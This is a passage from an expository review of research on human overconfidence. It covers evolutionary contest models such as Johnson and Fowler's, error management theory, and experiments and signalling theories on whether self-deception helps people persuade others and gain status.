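These can look very similar. Suppose there are 100 management posts and 1,000 equally able employees, 200 of whom are overconfident. Each row of the table ends with 40 overconfident managers and 60 others.

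| What happens | Who applies | Whom the panel chooses | What changes in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence earns office | Everyone | 20% of overconfident applicants, 7.5% of others | Nothing |
| The overconfident apply more | 100 overconfident, 150 others | 40% of each group | Nothing |
| Office breeds overconfidence | Everyone | 10% of each group | 20 of the 80 other managers become overconfident |

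The panel favours overconfident people only in the first row. In the second, it treats applicants alike, so a better interview would not change the outcome, but asking every qualified employee to apply might. In the third, the organisation chooses a fair sample of its employees, and some of them become overconfident once they have been promoted.

Experiments show that all three routes are possible. In the false-feedback experiment, overconfidence seems to have earned people influence. Among the online workers Mayoral and colleagues studied, overconfident people were more likely to apply. For the third route, they cite experiments by Nathanael Fast and others in which making people feel powerful raised their confidence in their own competence.

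Experience in office can also lower confidence. Chief executives who had recently lost money trading their own company's shares went on to make less overconfident acquisitions. If a personal loss can lower confidence, a run of lucky successes could plausibly raise it, and the people with the luckiest records are the ones who get promoted. A manager promoted by luck may credit his own skill, so even someone who used to judge himself accurately could look overconfident by the time researchers measure him.

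Belmi and colleagues suggest that class makes people overconfident and that overconfidence then helps them keep their position, but their survey data can't separate these effects either. The Australian school study is stronger on this point because it measured overconfidence a year before the gain in popularity. Even so, some other quality, such as cheerfulness, could have produced both the overconfidence and the popularity.

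If researchers measured junior managers' confidence and checked ten years later who had become an executive, they would know that high office hadn't caused the original overconfidence. But they still couldn't tell whether promotion panels preferred overconfident candidates or whether the others had never applied. To find out whether panels reward overconfidence with formal power, they would need a list of everyone who was eligible, a record of who applied, and a measure of ability that the panel's decision couldn't affect.

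## Evolutionary models in which overconfidence wins contests

In Goel and Thakor's tournament, overconfident managers reach the top because they take bigger risks, regardless of the impression they make on the board. Researchers use evolutionary models, which have no board, to test whether people who overrate their strength could do better than people who judge it accurately, just by going after prizes that others leave alone. In that case, overconfidence could spread even if nobody admired it.

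Johnson and Fowler built the best-known model of this kind in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011). They wanted to explain why natural selection and learning have not eliminated overconfidence, a false belief that leads people into damaging fights.

### A contest between two claimants

Two individuals come across a resource worth r, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one of them does, he takes it and loses nothing. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. If neither does, nobody gains anything.

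Each individual has a strength, or capability, θ (theta), but can't see an opponent's strength clearly. Player i perceives player j's strength as θⱼ + νᵢ, where the error νᵢ is either +ε or −ε with equal probability. He therefore overrates half of his opponents by ε and underrates the other half by the same amount. He perceives his own strength as θᵢ + kᵢ. The bias k is zero for an unbiased player, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. A player claims the resource if he thinks he is the stronger, that is, if

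θᵢ + kᵢ > θⱼ + νᵢ.

Only the comparison between oneself and an opponent matters, so overrating oneself by k has the same effect as underrating every opponent by k. This makes k a kind of overplacement.

If players made no errors and had no bias, they would never fight, because the weaker one would always give way. With errors, a player can win a fight (probability pW), lose one (pL) or take the resource unopposed (pO). His expected fitness is

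E = pW(r − c) + pL(−c) + pO·r.

Fitness can mean reproductive success, but Johnson and Fowler also apply the model to ideas and habits that people copy from those who do well.

### A worked example

Suppose the resource is worth 2, each side loses 1 if they fight, and the perception error is 1. The difference in strength between two players follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The figures below are calculated from the published model and don't appear in the paper.

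When both players are unbiased, each may overrate or underrate the other, which gives four equally likely combinations. The table shows the outcome of each, depending on the player's true lead over the opponent (negative if the player is weaker).

| Player's error | Opponent's error | Player claims if his lead is | Opponent claims if the player's lead is | Player takes it unopposed | Player fights and wins | Player fights and loses |
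|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates | Overrates | above 1 | below −1 | 0.159 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrates | Underrates | above 1 | below 1 | 0.159 | 0 | 0 |
| Underrates | Overrates | above −1 | below −1 | 0.841 | 0 | 0 |
| Underrates | Underrates | above −1 | below 1 | 0.159 | 0.341 | 0.341 |

Averaging the rows gives pO = 0.3293 and pW = pL = 0.0853. The player's expected payoff is 0.0853 × 1 − 0.0853 × 1 + 0.3293 × 2, or 0.659.

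An overconfident player with k = 1 adds 1 to his own strength, so he claims whenever his true lead is above 0 (if he overrates the opponent) or above −2 (if he underrates him). Repeating the steps for each pairing gives these results:

| Player | Opponent | Wins a fight | Loses a fight | Takes it unopposed | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 8.5% | 8.5% | 32.9% | 0.659 |
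| Overconfident | Unbiased | 17.1% | 15.3% | 41.5% | 0.847 |
| Unbiased | Overconfident | 15.3% | 17.1% | 17.6% | 0.335 |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 23.9% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 0.523 |

A lone overconfident player in an unbiased population earns 0.847 while the unbiased players earn 0.659, so overconfidence spreads. Once nearly everyone is overconfident, a remaining unbiased player earns only 0.335, compared with 0.523 for the overconfident players. An overconfident player therefore earns more than an unbiased one whatever the others are like, but an entirely overconfident population earns less per contest than the unbiased population it replaced.

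The loss comes from fighting, which happens in 48% of meetings between two overconfident players and 17% of meetings between two unbiased ones. But in another 17% of meetings, two unbiased players each think the other is stronger and both walk away from the resource, which two overconfident players never do. With these errors, avoiding that waste outweighs the extra fighting once the resource is worth more than about 3.6 times the cost of a fight. At r = 4, for instance, members of the overconfident population average 1.52, against 1.49 in an unbiased population. The spread of overconfidence therefore harms the group over a middle range of resource values and helps it slightly above that range.

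When the prize is small, overconfidence doesn't spread at all. At r = 0.5, an overconfident player who meets an unbiased one earns −0.031, while an unbiased player in the same position earns 0.037. An underconfident player (k = −1) would do better than either, at 0.045. Against unbiased opponents, a player with k = 1 comes out ahead of an unbiased one only if r/c is above about 0.90. (One equation in the paper's supplement puts this figure at 2.37, but it leaves out a term of one half.)

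### Which populations last

Johnson and Fowler looked for populations that resist invasion, meaning that a newcomer with any other level of confidence would do worse than the existing members. Which populations resist invasion depends on the benefit-cost ratio, r/c.

| r/c | Populations that resist invasion |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone overconfident (k = ε) |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident (k = ε) and underconfident (k = −ε) players, or everyone unbiased if perception errors are small enough |
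| Below 1/3 | Everyone underconfident (k = −ε), or, with moderate errors, a mixture of unbiased and very underconfident (k = −2ε) players |

The two thresholds follow from comparing an overconfident player with an underconfident one. The two players behave differently only when an opponent seems about as strong as they are, in which case the overconfident player challenges the opponent and the underconfident one doesn't. In half of these cases, the player is actually stronger than the opponent.

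If everyone else is overconfident, a weaker opponent in these close contests gives way half the time and a stronger one never does. The overconfident player's extra claims then bring him the resource half the time and a fight three quarters of the time, so they benefit him if r/2 is greater than 3c/4, or r/c is above 3/2. If everyone else is underconfident, a weaker opponent always gives way and a stronger one does so half the time. The extra claims then bring him the resource three quarters of the time and a fight one quarter of the time, so they benefit him if r/c is above 1/3.

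Between these thresholds, each type does best when it is rare. Overconfident players make up a share (3r − c)/(r + 2c) of the mixture, which is two thirds when the resource is worth as much as a fight costs.

Overconfidence stops growing at k = ε for a similar reason. In a population at that level, the only extra opponents a bolder player would challenge are certain to fight and beat him.

Errors that are always the same size are unrealistic, so Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation ε. They drew 10,000 combinations of r, c and ε. Overconfidence was the only stable outcome whenever r/c was above about 0.7, and underconfidence was the only stable outcome whenever it was below. Unbiased players survived only at the exact point where the two forces balanced. A contest among three individuals had about the same threshold. When c was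 smaller for winners than for losers, the threshold fell to about 0.6 if the winners' c was 80% of the losers', and to 0.45 if it was 20%.

The bias also grows as opponents become harder to judge, with players becoming more overconfident when prizes are large and more underconfident when they are small. Johnson and Fowler predict that people will be most overconfident about important things they understand poorly, such as new technologies, foreign enemies and untested leaders.

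That prediction is hard to reconcile with Moore and Healy's account, in which uncertainty about others leads people to rank themselves too low on hard tasks. The model doesn't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, and its players don't use what they know about opponents in general to adjust their estimates. It may describe a tendency that evolved slowly, but it can't explain why the same person overrates herself at one task and underrates herself at another.

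### Hawks and Doves

The model extends the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists use to study why animals with dangerous weapons seldom kill one another. Hawks fight for every resource, while Doves make a show of strength and retreat if attacked. Johnson and Fowler get the same two types by making k infinite, since an infinitely overconfident player always claims the resource and an infinitely underconfident one never does. In their version, Hawks take over if r is more than 2c. Otherwise Hawks coexist with Doves and make up 2r/(r + 2c) of the population.

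A moderately overconfident player can invade any of these populations. With r = 2 and c = 1, two Hawks who meet earn nothing on average, since each gains r half the time and loses c every time. A player with k = 1 earns about 0.26 against a Hawk. She wins just as many fights, but avoids those where the Hawk seems stronger even by her inflated estimate of herself. Her advantage depends on backing down from some fights, so a player who feared nobody would not have it.

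Players fight more when the prize is larger, both because there is more to win and because bolder types become common. *Rapid environmental change in games*, a later study of the Hawk-Dove game, found that this extra fighting can leave everyone worse off. When a resource is already worth at least half the loss from a fight over it, raising its value lowers the average payoff, because many more individuals choose to fight. Increasing the loss from a fight always raises the average payoff. A community troubled by overconfident rivals might therefore do better by increasing the losses from fighting than by enlarging the prize.

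### States that overrate their armies

Two-player contests leave out geography, alliances and the chance to build on earlier victories. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated wars among 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces to see whether overconfidence would still be an advantage. They had expected that it would not be, since an overconfident state fights all the wars that a state with an accurate view of its own strength would, plus extra ones against stronger enemies.

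Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor α when it decides whether to attack. A state with α = 1 judges its own resources accurately, and one with α = 1.6 overrates them by 60%. All states judge their neighbours' resources correctly, and only real resources affect who wins. At the start, half of the states overrate themselves and half underrate themselves.

In every round, each state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces and calculates its chance of beating each neighbour. It attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, if that chance is above one half. A state at war with several neighbours has to divide its resources among the wars. The winner of each war takes a province, and a state that loses its capital breaks up into independent provinces, which keep the state's level of confidence.

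Overconfident states came to dominate, but extremely overconfident ones did badly. The researchers repeated the simulation with all 162 combinations of several grid sizes, numbers of states and other settings. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 in every combination, averaging 1.6 and ranging from 1.05 to 3.09.

Part of the explanation is what the researchers call the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, so many are destroyed, but a few win several in a row, and each victory adds resources that make the next one easier. Overconfident states also tend to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as others do, which forces the victim to split its defences. These attacking alliances arise without any agreement. Defensive alliances would reduce the advantage of overconfidence, but they require coordination, which the simulation doesn't allow.

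Most runs ended with a single surviving state, so the result describes the typical conqueror more than the prospects of an overconfident state. The overconfident states that failed had already been eliminated, just as bold managers who failed are missing from those promoted for their results. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman acknowledge that overconfidence can be dangerous for any one state.

The advantage also shrinks as wars destroy more resources. When each side lost resources in proportion to the enemy forces it faced, final levels of confidence fell, and once these losses were high enough, overconfidence no longer won. The researchers doubt that overconfidence still benefits states today, citing studies showing that states have lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and most of those they started since 1945.

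In the simulation, overconfidence becomes more useful if states attack only when they think their chance of winning is well above one half, and underconfidence becomes more useful if they attack even when they think the odds are somewhat against them. Suppose that states require an 80% chance. An accurate state passes up a war that it has a 70% chance of winning, while an overconfident one thinks its chance is 85% and attacks. Its false belief makes up for a demanding rule, much as a chief executive's overconfidence can make up for too much caution in Goel and Thakor's model.

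### When one mistake costs more than another

Johnson and Fowler's result resembles an older idea, error management theory. A smoke alarm can go off when someone burns toast or stay silent during a fire. The second mistake is so much worse that engineers make alarms very sensitive and accept many false alarms. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, propose that evolution has shaped human judgement in the same way. If one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful kind.

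A bias toward the less harmful mistake can make people too fearful or too hopeful. Someone who jumps away from a stick because it looks like a snake loses a moment, but failing to recognize a real snake could kill her. When trying risks little and success would bring a lot, failing to try may be the worse mistake, so the theory predicts that people will overrate their chances. In Johnson and Fowler's model, one mistake is to claim a resource and lose the fight for it, and the other is to leave a resource that one could have had.

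Later models qualify this. According to *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best amount of bias depends on the difference between the harms done by the two mistakes, while the best amount of effort to put into telling situations apart depends on their sum. When both mistakes are very harmful, selection should therefore mainly improve judgement. In simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals and small cooperative groups evolved a bias away from the more harmful mistake. Large groups instead became accurate enough to avoid both mistakes by combining their members' judgements.

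### Whether boldness needs a false belief

Error management explains why acting boldly can be advantageous, but it is less clear why this would require a false belief. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, describe a gamble with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Anyone who knows the odds should take it, although he will nearly always lose a dollar. He doesn't need to think his chance of winning is better than 1%. McKay and Efferson (2010) had already raised this difficulty for the theory in *The Subtleties of Error Management*.

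In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) discuss models that explain overconfidence by its success in conflicts. They distinguish a cognitive bias, which is a distorted belief, from an outcome bias, which is behaviour that does worse than the best available. Someone with a cognitive bias may still behave in the best way. In *Born to be Biased?*, Jefferson (2017) gives the example of a person who thinks she has a 40% chance of reaching a goal when her real chance is 20%. If trying is worthwhile at 20%, someone with an accurate belief would try too.

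This objection is serious for Johnson and Fowler because of the rule their players follow. A player claims if he thinks he is stronger, and the rule contains neither r nor c, so an unbiased player behaves the same way however large the prize is. He can't reason that an opponent is probably stronger but that the prize is worth the risk. Only k can evolve, so selection can make players bolder only by giving them a false belief.

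Consider what an accurate player would do if he could weigh the stakes. Suppose perception errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an unbiased opponent seems half a unit stronger than he is. Large differences in strength are rare, so he should put part of the gap down to error. He then has a 36% chance of being the stronger. If he claims the resource, he will take it unopposed 42% of the time, win a fight 12% of the time and lose one 46% of the time. With r = 2 and c = 1, the claim is worth

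0.42 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 − 0.46 × 1 = 0.50.

Leaving the resource is worth nothing, so the accurate player should claim it even though he believes, correctly, that he is probably the weaker of the two. The model's "unbiased" player would leave it. If the prize were only 0.5, claiming it would be worth −0.31, and the accurate player would leave it too.

Even a player who can't do such sums doesn't need to overrate himself. The rule θᵢ + k > θⱼ + νᵢ is the same as θᵢ > θⱼ + νᵢ − k. A player who overrates himself by k therefore makes the same claims as one who sees himself accurately but is willing to take on anyone who seems up to k stronger. Their payoffs are also the same, so nothing in the model can favour the first over the second. The model shows that selection can favour boldness, and it produces overconfidence because it allows no other source of boldness.

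Accuracy has an advantage when the stakes vary. In the earlier example, where errors are always +1 or −1, suppose half of the contests are for a prize of 2 and half for 0.5, all against unbiased opponents. Under the published payoffs, no fixed k earns more than about 0.42 per contest, while a player who judges the odds correctly and weighs each prize earns about 0.49.

Johnson and Fowler partly anticipated the objection. They point out that their players behave as if they had calculated the expected payoff of a claim and compared it with the extra return they require for taking a risk. They see overconfidence as a shortcut to the same decisions. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) developed this answer in the same journal issue as the article by Marshall and colleagues.

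They argue that brains can't keep accurate records of how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does, and that combining this information would be slow and prone to error. Natural selection also produces imperfect solutions. A false belief may have required fewer resources than careful calculation, allowed faster reactions, or needed only a small change to existing abilities. A better solution may not have evolved if every intermediate step towards it would have made individuals less fit.

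These are good reasons to doubt that evolution would make people calculate their odds perfectly, but weaker reasons to expect it to give them a false belief. A fixed habit of challenging slightly stronger opponents is as quick as one of overrating oneself, and needs no more information. The same problem applies to Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman's argument that overconfidence leads to conquest more effectively than aggression or a taste for risk. They say that pure aggression ignores the odds and that weighing risks takes a lot of information. But a state that attacks whenever its enemy is less than 60% stronger avoids both problems without any mistaken belief.

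The point about small changes to existing abilities is more promising. If our ancestors already had a fixed tendency to give way to anyone who seemed stronger, an inflated view of themselves may have been more likely to evolve than a change in that tendency. Overconfidence could also have offset some other bias that selection couldn't remove. In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza consider one such case, the joint evolution of overconfidence, which prompts people to act, and loss aversion, which holds them back. Explanations like these need evidence about how the mind evolved, which a model of payoffs can't provide.

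The limited evidence gives the false-belief account little support. In an experiment by Efferson and colleagues, people made the less harmful of two mistakes more often when the consequences were unequal. But a prompt meant to activate a supposed evolved bias towards seeing intentional agents behind events had no detectable effect on their choices. That bias has nothing to do with self-confidence, so the experiment shows only that unequal consequences can change behaviour directly.

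Jefferson considered whether error management explains why people are too optimistic. If it does, they should be most optimistic where they lose little by trying and gain a lot by succeeding, but she found no good evidence of this. For example, people are less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their predictions, though that doesn't change what they stand to lose or gain by acting. Optimism can also discourage action. During an influenza outbreak at a college, people who were unrealistically optimistic about their risk were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. But findings on health are mixed, and one study of men with HIV linked optimism to healthier behaviour. Johnson and Fowler's model doesn't allow for complacency, because in it more confidence always leads to more claims.

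### Contests without an audience

In Johnson and Fowler's model, a player perceives her opponent's true strength with some random error, and the opponent's confidence has no effect on what she perceives. A stronger rival who gives way to an overconfident player has misjudged her strength by chance, and he would have made the same mistake if she had been modest. The states in the war simulation can't bluff either. The researchers excluded bluffing because overconfidence would obviously help if rivals believed it.

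This makes the result more striking, since it shows that overconfidence could help people even if it fooled nobody else. (The idea that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others is a separate argument.) But the model can't explain the experiments on status, because nobody in it judges anyone's competence, follows advice or grants respect. Winners get food, territory or money, which may bring them power, but the model doesn't cover whether other people would admire them for it.

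*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models a contest in which players see something closer to each other's confidence. Each player has a fixed ability, an inflated view of it, and a level of bluff that makes him look stronger to others. He compares the strength he thinks he has with the strength his opponent displays. Players are connected in a network and copy the overconfidence and bluffing of neighbours who do well.

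When nobody punished bluffers, bluffing and overconfidence both reached high levels, but bluffing rose further. A bluffer benefits as soon as an opponent backs down, whereas overconfidence can lead a player into a fight he loses. More capable players ended up with more of both traits because they seldom lost when challenged.

The researchers then added a penalty: a player exposed by a fight could drop to the lowest levels of overconfidence and bluffing in the population, as if he had lost his reputation. When the penalty was certain and players were inclined to fight, which made exposure common, overconfidence almost disappeared at every benefit-cost ratio the researchers tried. That ratio determines the outcome in Johnson and Fowler's model, but it hardly affected overconfidence in this one.

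However, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues assume the penalty, and the people in Tenney and colleagues' experiments often forgave a confident manner. Even in this later model, players react to a display only by claiming a resource or leaving it. To explain status, a model would also need onlookers who watch the contest and decide whom to follow.

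## Why people might believe their own exaggerations

A person who wants status can bluff, claiming more ability than he thinks he has. Suppose an engineer knows he is average but tells a new employer that he is excellent. He gets the credit and still knows which projects to avoid. An engineer who sincerely thinks he is excellent makes the same claim, but then volunteers to design a bridge that is beyond his ability. If both impress the employer equally, the bluffer does better, much as bluffing did better than overconfidence in Li, Szolnoki and colleagues' contest model. Status-enhancement theory therefore has to explain what people gain by believing their own exaggerations.

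The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people believe their own exaggerations because sincere claims are harder to see through. Dawson and de Meza agree that sincerity persuades, but they argue that observers trust a high opinion of oneself because it is dangerous for anyone without the ability to match, so they learn something true from it. When an engineer sincerely exaggerates his skill, the employer is fooled on Trivers's account, while on Dawson and de Meza's she can still learn about his ability from his self-belief, provided she allows for some exaggeration.

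### Sincerity as a disguise

Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, and he and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the idea at length in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). Liars can give themselves away by hesitating, straining their voice or forcing a smile, and keeping the truth in mind while telling a different story takes effort. People who believe their own exaggerations have nothing to conceal. Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deceivers may face milder punishment if others find them out, because people treat an honest mistake less harshly than a lie.

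The value of that last benefit depends on the kind of punishment. A surgeon who sincerely overrated his skill may escape blame for lying, but patients still have no reason to let him operate again. Strong evidence can restore trust, as Pozzi and Mazzarella found, but people who overrate themselves often lack such evidence.

The working paper *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2016) defines a lie as the gap between what someone claims and what she privately believes. It assumes that bigger lies are easier to detect and that people dislike telling them more. Suppose a job candidate thinks she has a 50% chance of being the best applicant and is willing to exaggerate by 20 points, so she says 70%. If she comes to believe her chance is 60%, she can say 80% with a lie of the same size, or still say 70% and lie by only 10 points. Schwardmann and van der Weele call this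 useful shift in belief self-deception, and don't assume that she still knows the truth deep down.

The theory predicts that people will become more overconfident when they expect to have to persuade someone, and that the extra confidence will make them more convincing. This confidence should help most against observers who are good at spotting lies.

### Paying people to convince an interviewer

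Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested these predictions in the published version of the paper. In the first experiment, 288 people in Munich took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them, the contestants, then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group. The control group heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two. Half of each group is in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. A follow-up repeated this step with 400 people.

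| | Contestants | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 62.0% | 57.8% | 4.2 points (0.01 to 8.4) |
| Follow-up | 60.8% | 54.4% | 6.4 points (1.8 to 10.9) |

The first result is statistically significant only if it includes one control group member's estimate of 5%. The follow-up result is more robust, and the two experiments combined give an estimated effect of between 3 and 9 points.

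Schwardmann and van der Weele regard the chance to win money for honest estimates as strong evidence that participants believed what they reported. Each person named the probability at which a lottery ticket would be as attractive as a bet on being in the top two. A computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than the number they had named, they got a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, they got the bet on themselves. As with Moore and Healy's quiz payments, honest answers earn the most on average, but small exaggerations cost very little. If every probability is equally likely to come up, an exaggeration of d lowers the chance of winning by d²/2. With the €3 prize in the first experiment, exaggerating by six percentage points costs about half a cent on average.

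Contestants may therefore have deliberately skewed their answers despite the payment. A better reason to think they were sincere is that no other participant would see the estimates. The follow-up also tested whether people wanted to look consistent to the experimenter, and found no sign of it.

To find out whether confidence persuades, the experimenters gave each contestant a hint that was sometimes misleading. A computer drew a ball from an urn in which 15 of the 20 balls were black if the contestant was in the top two, and 5 if not. A contestant who was 60% confident of being in the top two should become 82% confident after a black ball and 33% confident after a red one. Because the draw was random, some contestants became more confident than others who had done equally well.

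Members of the control group then acted as employers. In each interview, a contestant stated in one sentence their percentage chance of being in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language. Employers could earn money for judging contestants accurately.

When employers had no special training, each percentage point of confidence a contestant gained by chance raised the employers' estimate of that contestant by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The effect was still 0.29 points when the contestant's stated number was held constant. Employers must have been responding to something besides the number, such as voice or expression, as Trivers would expect.

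Random assignment shows that both steps are causal. Expecting to persuade someone raised people's confidence, and higher confidence made people more persuasive. But the second step compared contestants who happened to draw different balls, and a black ball is real evidence, so believing it isn't self-deception. Linking the steps requires assuming that confidence is equally persuasive whatever its source. On that assumption, the extra four to six points of confidence from expecting an interview would raise an employer's estimate by only one or two points. Small leads could still matter, because employers' two highest-rated contestants got the money.

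### When employers knew how to look for lies

Two thirds of the employers took a short tutorial on signs of lying, such as fidgeting, touching the face and breathing fast. The benefit of sincere belief disappeared with these employers. The estimated effect of an extra point of confidence was −0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.10. Schwardmann and van der Weele had predicted that sincere belief would help contestants most with trained employers, as it should if it works by removing signs of lying. In the working paper's analysis, trained employers also gave more weight to contestants' real performance.

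This doesn't fit the theory well. Confidence helped only with employers who hadn't learned what to look for, which suggests that those employers simply took confidence as a sign of skill. Confident contestants may have been no better than others at hiding lies.

Half of the contestants who faced trained employers knew about the training beforehand. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected this warning to increase self-deception, but it raised contestants' private confidence by only 1.8 points, well within the margin of error. For unwarned contestants, each extra point of private confidence raised the number they told employers by about half a point. For warned contestants, private confidence made almost no difference to the number they gave, which was about five points higher on average than the number unwarned contestants gave. The researchers suggest that the warning made the interview seem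 like a game in which lying was part of playing well. If so, people who feel free to bluff can make bold claims without believing them.

### Students and their classmates

In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) looked for the same effect among people with real reasons to judge one another. At the start of a course and again about six weeks later, they asked 73 university students to predict their own and their classmates' marks. Classmates overrated overconfident students and underrated underconfident ones.

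Nobody assigned the students' confidence at random, so the study can't show that their confidence misled anyone. The pattern could arise even if every prediction was sensible. Suppose a student usually scores 65, and she and her classmates expect another 65, but she is ill on the day and scores 55. She and her classmates have all overrated her by ten points, although nobody deceived anyone. The Munich experiment avoids this problem because chance made some contestants more confident.

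### Self-belief as a peacock's tail

Trivers's account also doesn't explain why employers would take sincere confidence at face value if they knew that most people sincerely overrate themselves. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, try to explain this with the handicap principle of the biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes it harder to escape predators. Only a healthy bird can survive with a large one, so a large tail is a reliable sign of health.

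Dawson and de Meza argue that self-belief works the same way, for two reasons. First, high self-belief harms able people less. A near-expert driver who thinks he is perfect is much less likely to crash than a novice who thinks the same. Second, able people gain more when others think well of them. Dawson says in a University of Bath statement about the research that confidence helps people get opportunities, but ability determines who succeeds once they have them.

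An invented example shows how these differences could make overconfidence informative. Suppose some applicants have an ability of 40 and the rest have an ability of 60. Employers can see how highly applicants think of themselves, but not how able they are. An applicant with self-belief b and ability a loses (b − a)²/50 through bad decisions. Being thought to have an ability of 60 rather than 40 is worth 18 to a less able applicant and 30 to a more able one.

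| Self-belief | Loss to a less able applicant (gain: 18) | Loss to an able applicant (gain: 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 65 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 24.5 | 4.5 |

If able applicants saw themselves accurately, at 60, less able ones would benefit from thinking just as highly of themselves, because they would lose 8 and gain 18. Employers could then learn nothing from a self-belief of 60. At 70, less able applicants would lose as much as they gained, so copying would no longer be worthwhile. Able applicants therefore have to overrate themselves by about ten points to stand out, and they lose only 2 by doing so. Employers who understand this correctly treat a self-belief of 70 as an ability of 60. They would mistake an able applicant who saw herself accurately for a less able one. De Meza likewise notes that, in this theory, people discount one another's self-belief,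 so anyone who isn't overconfident gets less credit than he deserves.

The least able applicants in this example have nobody to outdo, so they see themselves accurately. If there were also a group with an ability of 80, and passing for one of them would bring the middle group a further gain of 22.5, the top group would have to raise its self-belief to 95 before the middle group stopped copying it. The top group would then overrate itself by 15 points. Dawson and de Meza describe this escalation as an arms race. It leaves people overconfident in general, but their self-belief still carries information about their ability.

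Some biologists now reject the Zahavis' claim that a signal must handicap its sender to be honest, but the example doesn't depend on that claim. Able applicants lose very little by sending the signal, and it stays honest because less able applicants would lose far more by copying them.

### Bold talk and cautious action

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, seems to undermine this account. If people talk boldly but act cautiously, their overconfidence might not harm them, and then others could learn nothing from it. Dawson and de Meza reply that caution offsets overconfidence only roughly, because people can't adjust their caution precisely for every situation.

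For example, suppose two founders each think they have a 60% chance of success, and both weigh a pound lost as heavily as two pounds gained. One founder's real chance is 55% and the other's is 40%. A venture would bring in £140,000 if it worked and lose £100,000 if it failed. Both accept, because they value it at 0.6 × £140,000 − 0.4 × £200,000 = £4,000. On average, the able founder gains £32,000 and the less able one loses £4,000. If success would bring in only £100,000, both decline, which saves the less able founder an average loss of £20,000. Caution about losses prevents this larger loss, but the same self-belief still costs the less able founder more.

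People also don't advertise their caution, so it needn't make them look less confident. But if a person can hide his caution, he may also be able to hide an accurate opinion of himself, which is a problem for the theory. A less able applicant who rates himself 40 but acts as if he rated himself 70 avoids the bad decisions and still gets the job. If many people could do this, employers could learn nothing about ability from a confident manner. The signalling account depends on Trivers's premise that people can't easily fake self-belief, and so far the evidence for that premise is poor. Actors won people's trust in Tenney and colleagues' experiments, and advisers in Hertz and colleagues' game raised their stated certainty when a client ignored them.

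### Whether able people are more overconfident

Dawson and de Meza's main evidence concerns the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who do badly on a test overestimate their scores the most. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported it in 1999 and concluded that unskilled people lack the awareness to see how badly they are doing. The signalling account implies roughly the opposite pattern, with able people overestimating themselves more, because they have more to gain from high self-belief and less to lose from it.

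Luck could produce much of the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Suppose two equally skilled students each expect 6 out of 10, but one scores 4 and the other 8 because of which questions came up. Grouping students by score would make the low scorer look overconfident and the high scorer too modest. Grouping them by expected score avoids this error but introduces a similar one, because anyone who happens to guess too high lands in the confident group. Dawson and de Meza used a method that allows for chance in both scores and guesses to reanalyse data on several thousand people. They found that people with high expectations did better and were also more overconfident. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, the most able people overrated themselves the most.

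*Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (Feld, Sauermann and De Grip, 2017) also corrected for luck, but found a different result. It studied economics students' predictions of their exam grades, using their grade averages as a second measure of skill. Less skilled students were still more overconfident, though the relationship was weaker than a simple comparison suggested. The tasks or statistical methods may explain the difference between the two results, but for now it is doubtful that able people are generally more overconfident. Even if they are, more praise and success could explain it, without any advantage from signalling.

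### Whether observers are fooled or informed

Some of the earlier findings suggest that observers learn nothing true about people's ability from their confidence. Competence predicted none of the cues in Anderson and colleagues' lens analysis, and where people ranked themselves in Belmi and colleagues' trivia study was almost unrelated to their real rank. But confidence could still signal abilities that show up over years, which these tasks didn't measure. The Munich participants' self-belief was more informative. Test scores explained nearly a quarter of the variation in it, so an employer who knew what participants privately believed would have learned something about how they had done.

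Experiments that change people's confidence at random can't show which account is right, because both predict that false praise or a lucky black ball will make people more persuasive. If self-belief is normally a good sign of ability, observers should trust it, and so will misjudge someone whose confidence an experimenter has inflated. The rise in confidence among people who expected an interview is clearer evidence for Trivers's account. Dawson and de Meza describe overconfidence as hardwired, which gives no particular reason to expect it to grow within minutes of an offer of €15.

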